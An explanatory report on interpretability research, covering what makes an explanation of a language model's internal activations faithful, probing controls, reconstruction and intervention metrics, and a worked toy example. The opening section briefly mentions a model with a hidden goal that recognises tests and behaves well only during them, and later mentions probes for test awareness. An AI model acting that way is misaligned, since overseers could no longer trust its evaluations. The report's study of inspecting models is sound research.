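# What It Means for an Explanation of an Internal Representation to Be Faithful

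## What is a faithful explanation of the activity inside a network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Looking at the weights does not show how the network arrives at an answer, which is what interpretability research tries to find out. In much of this research, a researcher picks a point inside the network, records the numbers that appear there while the network processes some input, and explains what they represent, such as the language of a text or the age of the person typing.

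The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing behaviour is often not enough. Two networks can give identical answers on every test but compute them in different ways, and a model that has learned to recognise tests may behave well only during them. So anyone who suspects that a model has a hidden goal has a reason to look inside it. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes the network's internal activity accurately, but there is more than one thing it can be accurate about: the information a layer holds, what the rest of the network computes from that information, or the causal role of the content that the explanation names.

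### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, networks that take in text and produce a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The network first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called its embedding. From then on, each position in the text has a vector of fixed length, which the network's layers update one after another.

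Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: at the word "it", attention can bring over what an earlier position holds about the noun that "it" refers to. The feedforward part, which many papers call the MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Neither part overwrites the running vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on, so that

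vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feedforward output.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more table of weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

The running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so information can remain there long after layers have stopped using it.

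An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces at one position while the network processes an input. Unlike weights, which stay the same across inputs, activations change with every word. Many authors, including Ferrando and colleagues, use "representation" as a synonym for "activation". The word is convenient, but it implies that the numbers stand for something, which is usually the question in dispute.

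### Directions and features

The residual stream is a list of several thousand numbers, and there is little reason to think that each number has its own meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream's whole coordinate system, rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before, so no single coordinate is special. Individual units inside the feedforward part are special, but researchers keep finding units there that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

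They therefore look for directions. An activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across all of those entries. To measure how far an activation extends along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the total is high whenever the text is French and low otherwise, the direction is a candidate for "French". A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept. On this picture an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

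activation ≈ a₁ × feature₁ + a₂ × feature₂ + …,

with most of the weights at or near zero for any particular input. The list of features can be longer than the list of numbers. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly so, and according to the superposition hypothesis networks make use of this room.

Barez and colleagues treat both ideas as working hypotheses. Simple directions work well for many concepts, but there are documented counterexamples, including concepts that seem to lie along curved surfaces. Authors also define "feature" differently. For Ferrando and colleagues, a feature represents a property of the input that a human can interpret. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict the presence of the concept and be causally relevant to it. The weaker definition is safer to start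 with because it doesn't assume causal relevance before someone has tested it.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. To build a probe that detects French, the researcher collects activations from French and non-French texts, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Researchers usually use a linear probe, which is defined by a direction in activation space and a threshold along it.

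A probe requires someone to choose the property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second model that learns a large dictionary of features and how to reconstruct activations from a few of them at a time. The features are unlabeled, so people or other language models label each one based on the texts on which it is active.

Other tools interfere with the computation. Ablation removes a component or a direction from the activation and lets the network continue running. If the behaviour changes, the removed part mattered in some way. If the behaviour stays the same, the removed information may still have been in use, because the same information is often also stored elsewhere in the network.

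In patching, a researcher saves all or part of an activation that the network produced on one input and inserts it while the network processes another. For example, the researcher might save a middle-layer activation from a French sentence and insert it at the same layer while the network processes an English one. If the network then continues in French, the inserted activation was enough to switch the output language.

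Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation, scaled to the desired strength. One simple way to compute the vector is to average the activations over examples that show some behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. Steering often works for controlling a model, but it is weaker as evidence about mechanism. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering may act on several features at once or take a path that does not correspond to any clean mechanism.

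### Faithful and plausible

The word "faithful" came into this field from work on explaining models' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues, and complain that researchers had since confused faithfulness with plausibility. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process.

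It is easy to build a system that gives plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful. Suppose a model makes decisions, and a separate component, trained on justifications written by people, writes a short justification for each one. The component will learn to produce what a person would have written, but nothing in its training ties the text to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because an unconvincing one would at least put the judge on guard.

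Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and get better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Similarly, a label for a feature in a network's activations has only been shown to be plausible if the evidence for it is that it fits every example a researcher has looked at.

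Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Researchers often refuted explanation methods by counterexample, but a counterexample can always be found because an explanation is an approximation and will differ from the model on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg ask instead for a graded notion, under which a method could be faithful enough for one task but not another, or in one region of inputs but not elsewhere. They left how to measure the degree of faithfulness as a challenge to the field.

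Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, apply the definition to explanations of a network's internals and measure faithfulness numerically. Their explanations are small causal models, each made up of a few named variables and rules for how they depend on one another, and faithfulness is the degree to which such a model captures the network's reasoning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers, to add three numbers. The explanation "this layer holds the sum of the first two numbers, with the third still to be added" was partly accurate across a range of middle layers and fully accurate at none of them. They also found that an explanation with no internal structure, such as "the inputs go in and the answer comes out", is trivially faithful because it includes no details about the internals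 that could be wrong. In their experiments, hypotheses that covered more inputs scored lower. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless we also know how much internal structure the explanation specifies and how many inputs it covers.

Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful to the process behind its answer is a different question, because the model writes the explanation as part of its output, without anyone examining its activations.

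### What an activation encodes and what it does

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which wine goes with salmon, and the chatbot declines to answer. A researcher inspects a middle layer and reports, "This activation encodes that the user is a child, and that is why the model refused." The researcher is making both a content claim, about what the activation encodes, and a role claim, about what the encoded information does.

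Either claim can be false while the other is true. The layer may hold the information that the user is a child, perhaps because the user mentioned homework and a bedtime, but the developers may have trained the model to refuse every question about alcohol. The researcher is then right about the content but wrong about the role, since the model would have refused an adult too. Or the direction the researcher found may cause the refusal, so that removing it makes the model give the wine advice, but it may track misspellings and short sentences, whoever typed them. The researcher has then found the cause but misidentified what it represents. The model would refuse an adult typing in a hurry on a phone and recommend a wine to a child who writes well.

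The claims also need different evidence. Barez and colleagues advise that a probe can support the claim that a property is encoded but not, on its own, the claim that the model uses it. To support the claim about the property's role, researchers have to change the activation and observe the effect on the model's behaviour.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a study close to this example in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They used Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. They had no real conversations with known user ages, so they had language models play the users, producing 4,000 conversations across four age groups, the youngest being children under 13. They appended the opening of a reply, "I think the age of this user is", to each conversation and trained linear probes on the activation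 at the last token. The best accuracy on held-out conversations was 98%.

To test what role that information plays, they steered the model. They wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on the user's age, generated one answer while pushing the activations towards "adolescent" and another while pushing them towards "older adult", and asked GPT-4 to identify which was which. GPT-4 was right for 90% of the questions when the steering used directions from the age-reading probes. It was right for all of them when the directions came from a second set of probes, trained on the activation at the end of the user's own message, even though these probes were slightly worse at reading age, at 96%. For gender, education and socioeconomic status too, the probes that read the attribute best were not the ones that steered best. The margins are small and 30 questions is not many, but this pattern is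 what we would expect if reading a property and influencing behaviour through it are separate matters.

The 98% accuracy supports the content claim less strongly than it seems to. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little until one knows its floor, which is how well one could predict the same property from simple inputs, such as the wording of the conversation, without the model's activations. Garg rechecked four influential probing claims against such a floor, including the claim that models represent their users' demographics. Some held up, but the text itself largely explained others. If the text alone can match a probe's score, the score does not establish whether the model has estimated the user's age or only carries along words from which the age is easy to guess. Chen and colleagues observed that accuracy generally rises with depth and took this as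 a sign that the probe was not simply picking up the raw text. They may be right, but accuracy could also rise because attention needs several layers to bring information from the telltale words to the last position.

As for the role claim, the steering experiment shows that pushing along these directions can change answers. It compared adolescents with older adults and found a shift in the style and substance of advice. A further experiment would be needed to test whether a chatbot refuses an unsteered question because of an age it has inferred. That experiment would change the inferred age, leave everything else in the activation alone, and check whether the refusal goes away.

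## What are the three things an explanation can be faithful to?

An explanation can be faithful to the information in a layer, to what the rest of the network computes from that layer, or to how the network causally uses the content the explanation names. Suppose again that a researcher says a chatbot refused a request because its middle layer encodes that the user is a child. To test the first kind of faithfulness, the researcher could train a probe to read the user's age from the layer. To test the second, they could replace the real activation with one built from the explanation alone and see whether the chatbot still gives the same reply. To test the third, they could change only the encoded age and see whether the refusal goes away. The results can disagree because each experiment compares the explanation with something different.

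Here, h is the real activation, h′ is an activation rebuilt from the explanation, and f is the rest of the network, so f(h) is the network's normal output.

### Information

An explanation is faithful to the information if one can recover from the layer what the explanation says is there. A single claim passes this test if a decoder, a program that takes h and outputs the named property, is more accurate than suitable controls. Researchers have to state what kind of decoder they mean, because a powerful one can piece together a property from information scattered across the layer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) counts content as decodable only when a freshly fitted linear probe can read it.

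To test an explanation of the whole activation, one uses it to rebuild h and measures how close the result comes. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − h′‖² / E‖h − mean‖²

Here ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries, E is the average over many inputs, and the mean is the average activation. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and an exact reconstruction scores 1. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for pairs of language models in which one describes an activation in English and the other rebuilds it from the description. The pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

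A decoder tests whether a claim is true of the layer, while FVE measures how much of the layer's variance an explanation accounts for. For example, the claim "The text is in French" can be perfectly decodable and still account for almost none of the variance.

### Downstream computation

An explanation is faithful to the downstream computation if the rest of the network behaves the same when h′ replaces h. The test is to run the later layers on both and compare f(h′) with f(h).

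For a language model, f(h) is a list of probabilities for the next token, and there is more than one way to compare two such lists. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, use two measures. The first is based on cross-entropy (CE), the penalty a model incurs for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next:

CE recovered = (CE with mean − CE with h′) / (CE with mean − CE with h)

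A score of 1 means that the model predicts text as well with h′ as with h, and a score of 0 means that it predicts no better with h′ than with the mean activation. The second measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the full lists of probabilities and is 0 only if they are identical. KL divergence can detect changes that cross-entropy does not. Ognev and colleagues used features read from one model to rebuild the activations of another. Compared with using the second model's own features, this lowered CE recovered by only about 0.015 but roughly doubled the KL divergence.

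They also found that FVE and downstream behaviour can rank methods differently. They compared several ways of training one dictionary of features to serve four language models of about a billion weights each. On Qwen3, the USAE method reached an FVE of 0.760 and the crosscoder method only 0.679. Yet Qwen3 ran better on the crosscoder's reconstructions, with 94.2% of the cross-entropy recovered against 92.5%, and a KL divergence of 0.477 against 0.503. The same reversal occurred on Llama-3.2, while USAE did better on all three measures on OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. So a reconstruction can be further from the original and still preserve more of what the later layers use.

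### Causal use

An explanation is faithful to causal use if changing only the content it names changes behaviour in the way it predicts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reserve the word "faithful" for this sense, which requires a state to actually play the role in producing the output that the explanation attributes to it.

In a 2025 experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and activated one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation "this feature stands for the state, and the model looks up its capital" predicts "Sacramento", while a vaguer explanation, such as "this feature marks a geography question",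 does not.

One can run many such tests by patching part of an activation from one input into the network's run on another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this an interchange intervention and scores an explanation by its interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = share of interventions after which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction

Removing a component is weaker evidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance (whether changing a component affects behaviour) from causal role (what the component does). In their zebra finch example, suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so the immediate loss of song does not show what the region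 itself contributes.

### The three tests on a layer of four numbers

A small example shows how the tests come apart. Let a, b and c be independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A layer holds

h = (a, b, ab, 10c)

and the rest of the network outputs the sign of the third entry. The product ab is +1 when a and b agree and −1 when they differ, so the output shows whether they agree. An earlier layer has already done the comparison. The later layers only read off the result and ignore the other three entries.

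Every entry has mean 0, so the total variance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 100 = 103. We will consider three explanations of this layer.

The explanation "the layer holds c" is true, and it lets us rebuild h′ = (0, 0, 0, 10c), which captures 100 of the 103 units of variance, an FVE of about 97%. But it leaves out the third entry, whose sign the network uses. That entry is now 0, which has no sign, so the network's default output is right only half the time.

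FVE gives large entries more weight, whether or not the rest of the network uses them. If the fourth entry were c instead of 10c, the network would behave the same, but the same explanation would score 25%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length before scoring, but this would not help here because every h already has the same length.

The explanation "The layer holds whether a and b agree" gives h′ = (0, 0, ab, 0), which captures only 1 of the 103 units of variance, or about 1%, but preserves every output. The claim is true despite the low score, since a linear probe could read ab from the third entry without error.

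If that entry were missing, the answer would depend on the decoder. A decoder that multiplies a by b would still recover ab, but a linear probe could not, because no weighted sum of a and b separates the cases where they agree from those where they differ.

One explanation of h is "The layer holds a, b and c, and later layers compare a with b." All four entries can be rebuilt exactly from a, b and c, so FVE is 100% and every output is preserved. But the explanation puts the comparison in the wrong place. If we replace the first entry with the value of a from a randomly chosen other input and leave the rest alone, the explanation implies that the output will flip whenever the new value differs from the old one, which is half the time. The output never flips, because the third entry has not changed, so the explanation is wrong about half of these swaps. The reconstruction did not reveal the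 error because the program that rebuilt h computed ab itself and put it where later layers read it.

| Explanation | FVE | Outputs preserved | Swaps predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The layer holds c" | 97% | 50% (chance) | makes no prediction |
| "The layer holds whether a and b agree" | 1% | 100% | makes no prediction |
| "The layer holds a, b and c, and later layers compare a with b" | 100% | 100% | 50% |

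We can't predict the effect of a swap from the explanations "holds c" and "holds whether a and b agree" because they leave out what the network does with the content. If we add "in the third entry, and later layers output its sign" to the explanation about agreement, we can predict that inserting the third entry from another input should produce that input's output, and this prediction is correct for every swap.

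### Which senses imply which

If FVE is exactly 1, then h′ equals h and the rest of the network must behave the same. If FVE is any lower, the missing part may be what affects the network's behavior, as with the missing 3% in the explanation about c.

Preserving the output guarantees only that the explanation contains enough information to determine it, which may be a tiny part of what the layer holds. The explanation about comparing a with b shows that even a perfect score on both tests does not establish causal use. *Causal Abstraction* points out that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy if each intervention takes its replacement from the same input it is applied to. The faulty explanation would score 100% under that restriction, because its error only shows when the two inputs differ.

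Causal use requires information, because inserting part of an activation can reliably change the output as predicted only if that part carries enough information to tell apart the values that lead to different outputs. The rest of the network can decode this information, but a linear probe may be unable to.

An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of swaps may not reconstruct the whole layer well either. Suppose the network had a second output, the sign of c. The explanation about agreement would still correctly predict how swapping the third entry changes the first output, but if we ran the network on (0, 0, ab, 0), the second output would no longer depend on c.

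### One word, several requirements

*Use and usability* (2026), in discussing what it takes to be a representation, similarly separates states that carry potentially useful information from states that contribute to behaviour. For example, when someone judges the average direction of a field of moving dots, their brain states may carry information about the directions of many individual dots, but perhaps only some of those states affect the judgement.

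*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes three conditions from the philosopher Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and one can make the activation misrepresent the property. To test the third condition, one runs the model on an input that lacks the property, patches in the information from an input that has it, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to treat the first input as having the property. In the four-number layer, the third entry meets all three conditions for "a and b agree". The first entry carries information about a, but the network does not use it.

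The word "faithful" has an even wider range of meanings. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the model's activations at every layer, so matching outputs alone is not enough. A forum post, *how far can observation take us*, defines observational faithfulness as producing the same output as the full model on every input in some domain. By that definition, the explanation that later layers compare a with b is faithful.

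An explanation that only matches a network's results is not faithful by the standard of Olah (2025), who worries in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a replacement for part of a network may reach the same results by a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in a small model whose true computation is known. Cross-layer transcoders, which replace parts of a network with more readable features, can turn a computation of several steps into a sum of single-step ones that matches the original's behaviour.

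Dingeto uses "faithfulness" for individual claims in a written explanation, and explicitly not for whether the explanation describes the downstream computation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the word to language models' explanations of their own answers. Such an explanation counts as faithful if reading it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. This tests the explanation's value to a reader and doesn't require looking at activations.

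Researchers who agree on a definition of faithfulness can still disagree about which explanation is more faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies explanations that identify which parts of an input mattered to a prediction. Everyone in that literature wants explanations to reflect the model's behaviour accurately, yet Shanklin and colleagues prove that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

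One of the measures keeps only the words the explanation picks out and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another deletes those words and checks whether the prediction changes. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive if it contains either "superb" or "wonderful", and a review contains both. An explanation that picks out only "superb" does perfectly on the first measure but fails the second completely, because "wonderful" still makes the prediction positive. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement to be faithful is incomplete without specifying what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on the claim, and how to combine the results. Their proofs concern inputs rather than activations, but the same choices arise for activations, as the difference between FVE and CE recovered shows.

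### Having a concept and predicting a label

Researchers often say that a model "has" a concept when they have only shown that a probe predicts a label. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as confusing two standards. An explanation is ontologically faithful if it accurately describes what is in the model, and instrumentally adequate if it serves a purpose, such as predicting or controlling behaviour, whether or not the description is accurate.

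Joshi and colleagues use the example of the claim that BERT, an early language model, encodes parts of speech. A linear probe on BERT's activations identifies them with over 97% accuracy, which is instrumentally adequate for labeling words. But they also cite a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from BERT's activations and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much BERT's word prediction depended on it. So the probe's accuracy alone does not show that BERT computes with parts of speech.

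Successful steering does not settle the question either, for the reasons Barez and colleagues give. In this report's terms, causal use comes closest to ontological faithfulness, but only for the interventions someone has tried.

Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal by Nanda and colleagues (2025) to judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks, and object that such success tells us little about other cases unless the task has picked out structure in the model that also matters there. For example, probes built on SAE features have failed when the data changed.

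However, Joshi and colleagues do not demand a uniquely true description of the model. They hold that what one can learn about it depends on how one can interact with it. For example, a magnetised and an unmagnetised iron filing look and weigh the same, and one needs a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, the two accounts of where the four-number network compares a with b agree on every ordinary input and differ only when someone intervenes on the layer.

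Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They attribute this to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field rather than to unreliable findings. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without implying causation.

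## What does a successful probe show about the information in a layer?

If a probe reads a property from a layer with 97% accuracy, one can predict the property from that layer's activations. It is harder to tell how much the layer itself contributes to that accuracy. The probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples, so it may have learned to compute the property from information that the layer merely passes along. It may rely on something that happens to accompany the property in the data, such as the layout of a question. The words of the input may also indicate the property so clearly that a probe would succeed on any layer that preserves them.

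Researchers worked out most of the controls for these problems between 2019 and 2021, on language models that are long out of date, but the problems persist. In 2025 and 2026, several probes for truth and for awareness of being tested turned out to depend heavily on the format or task of their training data.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how well a probe could do by memorising. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. They then invented a control task by drawing a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and keeping it fixed in all contexts. If "love" drew the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing in ELMo's training could have prepared it for these tags, so the probe has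 to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang compare the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the neural network could have reached much of its score by memorising. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points.

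Selectivity also complicated a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The higher accuracy on the first layer may not mean that this layer represents parts of speech better. Individual words may just be easier to recognise there, which helps a probe that relies on word identity.

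Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same problem with a new probing method, which scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity can mean that the probe is too powerful or that the layer makes words easy to identify.

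A control task also has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the real probes scored about 0.28 higher than the shuffled ones on Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 higher on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

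### Counting the effort

Hewitt and Liang had to tune the probe's size by hand. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) avoids this by measuring both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99. At the start, however, neither has a trained probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without one, and both sides train identical probes on them. They use these probes for the next block of labels, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with larger and larger blocks. The total is

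code length = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K the number of possible labels. The sum runs over all later labels, each scored by the probe trained on the blocks before it. If the layer presents the property in a simple form, the probe learns it from few examples and the code is short.

On ELMo's word embeddings, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones. One layer up, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. It clearly separated ELMo's two upper layers, whose ranking by accuracy depended on the random seed.

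### Untrained networks and plain inputs

Researchers can also put a probe's score in context by running the same probe on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word embeddings into an untrained network, and a probe on that network reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, 0.3 points below ELMo's trained second layer. The untrained network still mixes information from neighbouring words into each position, and the probe can learn to predict the tags from that mixture.

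Voita and Titov ran a similar comparison on a larger dataset. The probe scored 91.3% on the word embeddings alone, 95.7% on the first layer of an untrained network above them, and 97.8% on the first layer of trained ELMo. About two thirds of the improvement over the embeddings therefore did not require training the layers above them. The gap in code length was wider, with 294 kilobits for the untrained layer and 192 for the trained one.

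The word embeddings are an input-only baseline, like the floor that Garg recommends. Subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's score can mislead when the two hold different information about the property. Suppose the word alone determines the part of speech for 90% of words, and a layer holds the part of speech only for the other 10%. A probe on the layer would score far lower than a probe on the embeddings, so subtraction would give a negative number, even though the layer holds exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

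Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both:

conditional score = performance(baseline and layer) − performance(baseline and zeros)

The zeros fill the place of the layer, so both probes take inputs of the same size. In the example, the layer would now get credit for the 10% it contributes. Hewitt and colleagues applied this method to RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019. Simple subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word embeddings fades, while the information that depends on context persists. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

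In the study of chatbots by Chen and colleagues, the equivalent test would be whether a probe predicts the user's age better from the activation and the wording of the conversation together than from the wording alone.

### Can a layer hold more than its input?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If probing is supposed to measure how much information a layer holds about a property, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information:

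I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property, R is the layer's activations, H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one has seen the activations. According to the data processing inequality, no computation on a piece of data can increase its mutual information with anything else. The network computes R from the input sentence S and nothing else, so

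I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

The layer cannot contain less information about the property than the sentence does either, as long as different sentences never produce exactly the same activations. In that case, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations and work out the property from there. The layer and the sentence therefore contain the same amount of information about the property. This means a layer contains information about parts of speech if the sentence does, and one knows whether the sentence does without training a probe.

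The argument also applies to an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct, and to information about whether a statement is true. The text "37 + 15 = 52" determines whether the equation is correct, so any layer from which one can recover the text contains that information, even if the network cannot add.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because every probe gives a lower bound on mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, a probe that finds linguistic structure is no different from one that learns the task. They also objected that control tasks penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

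Pimentel and colleagues tested multilingual BERT in eleven languages against fastText, word vectors that ignore context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39 bits, and the best probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23. BERT beat fastText in only five of the languages. In Basque, BERT left more uncertainty than fastText (0.36 bits against 0.29), which should be impossible, because one can in principle recover the word from BERT's activation. They attributed this to limited training data. Real probes are evidently sensitive to how easy information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define ease of extraction properly, but did not attempt a definition themselves.

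### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed a definition. They start from encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so the messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family of decoders, V, and ask how much those decoders can extract:

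I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average of −log₂ p(T | R) that any decoder in V can approach, and H_V(T) is the same quantity for decoders that do not see R. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(T) − H_V(T | R) is ordinary mutual information.

For example, if a yes-or-no property is true half the time, H_V(T) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer, it leaves −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits of uncertainty, so the layer holds about 0.85 bits of linearly usable information about the property.

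The amount of usable information can grow from one layer to the next. Suppose one layer holds only a and b, the independent ±1 numbers from the earlier four-number example, and the property is again whether they agree. The mutual information is 1 bit, because a and b determine the property. The linearly usable information is 0. A linear threshold can classify three of the four combinations correctly, but any confidence that reduces the probe's total loss on those three increases its loss on the fourth by at least as much, so its best prediction is 50% every time. If the next layer computes the product ab, a linear probe can read the property directly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

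Mutual information stays at 1 bit, so the data processing inequality still holds. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing makes existing information more usable without adding any. Measuring usable information instead of mutual information answers the objection from Pimentel and colleagues. Hewitt and colleagues, who built conditional probing on this theory, accept that a layer has no more mutual information with a property than its input does, and conclude that probing should not try to measure mutual information.

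### What a linear probe assumes

To measure usable information, a researcher has to choose a family of decoders. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how the layer encodes the property. Choosing a linear probe means hypothesizing that a weighted sum of the layer's entries is enough to predict the property. Linear probes are of particular interest because the later parts of a transformer begin by multiplying the residual stream by weight matrices, so a property that a linear probe can decode is available to them in one step.

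Those later parts also apply nonlinear functions, though, and may use information that a linear probe misses. A linear probe's failure is therefore evidence only against a linear encoding. If a more powerful probe succeeds, it can be hard to tell whether it has found a nonlinear one. In Hewitt and Liang's second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, and a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0%. This might mean that ELMo encodes some grammar in a form that the simpler probe cannot extract. But the more powerful probe also scored 93.0% on the control task, so its advantage could come from memorising.

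Linear probes can memorise too, as the 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows. A linear probe on a residual stream with several thousand entries can fit almost any labelling of a few thousand training examples. Only its accuracy on new examples is therefore worth reporting, and those examples have to differ from the training set in the right ways.

### Probes that read the format

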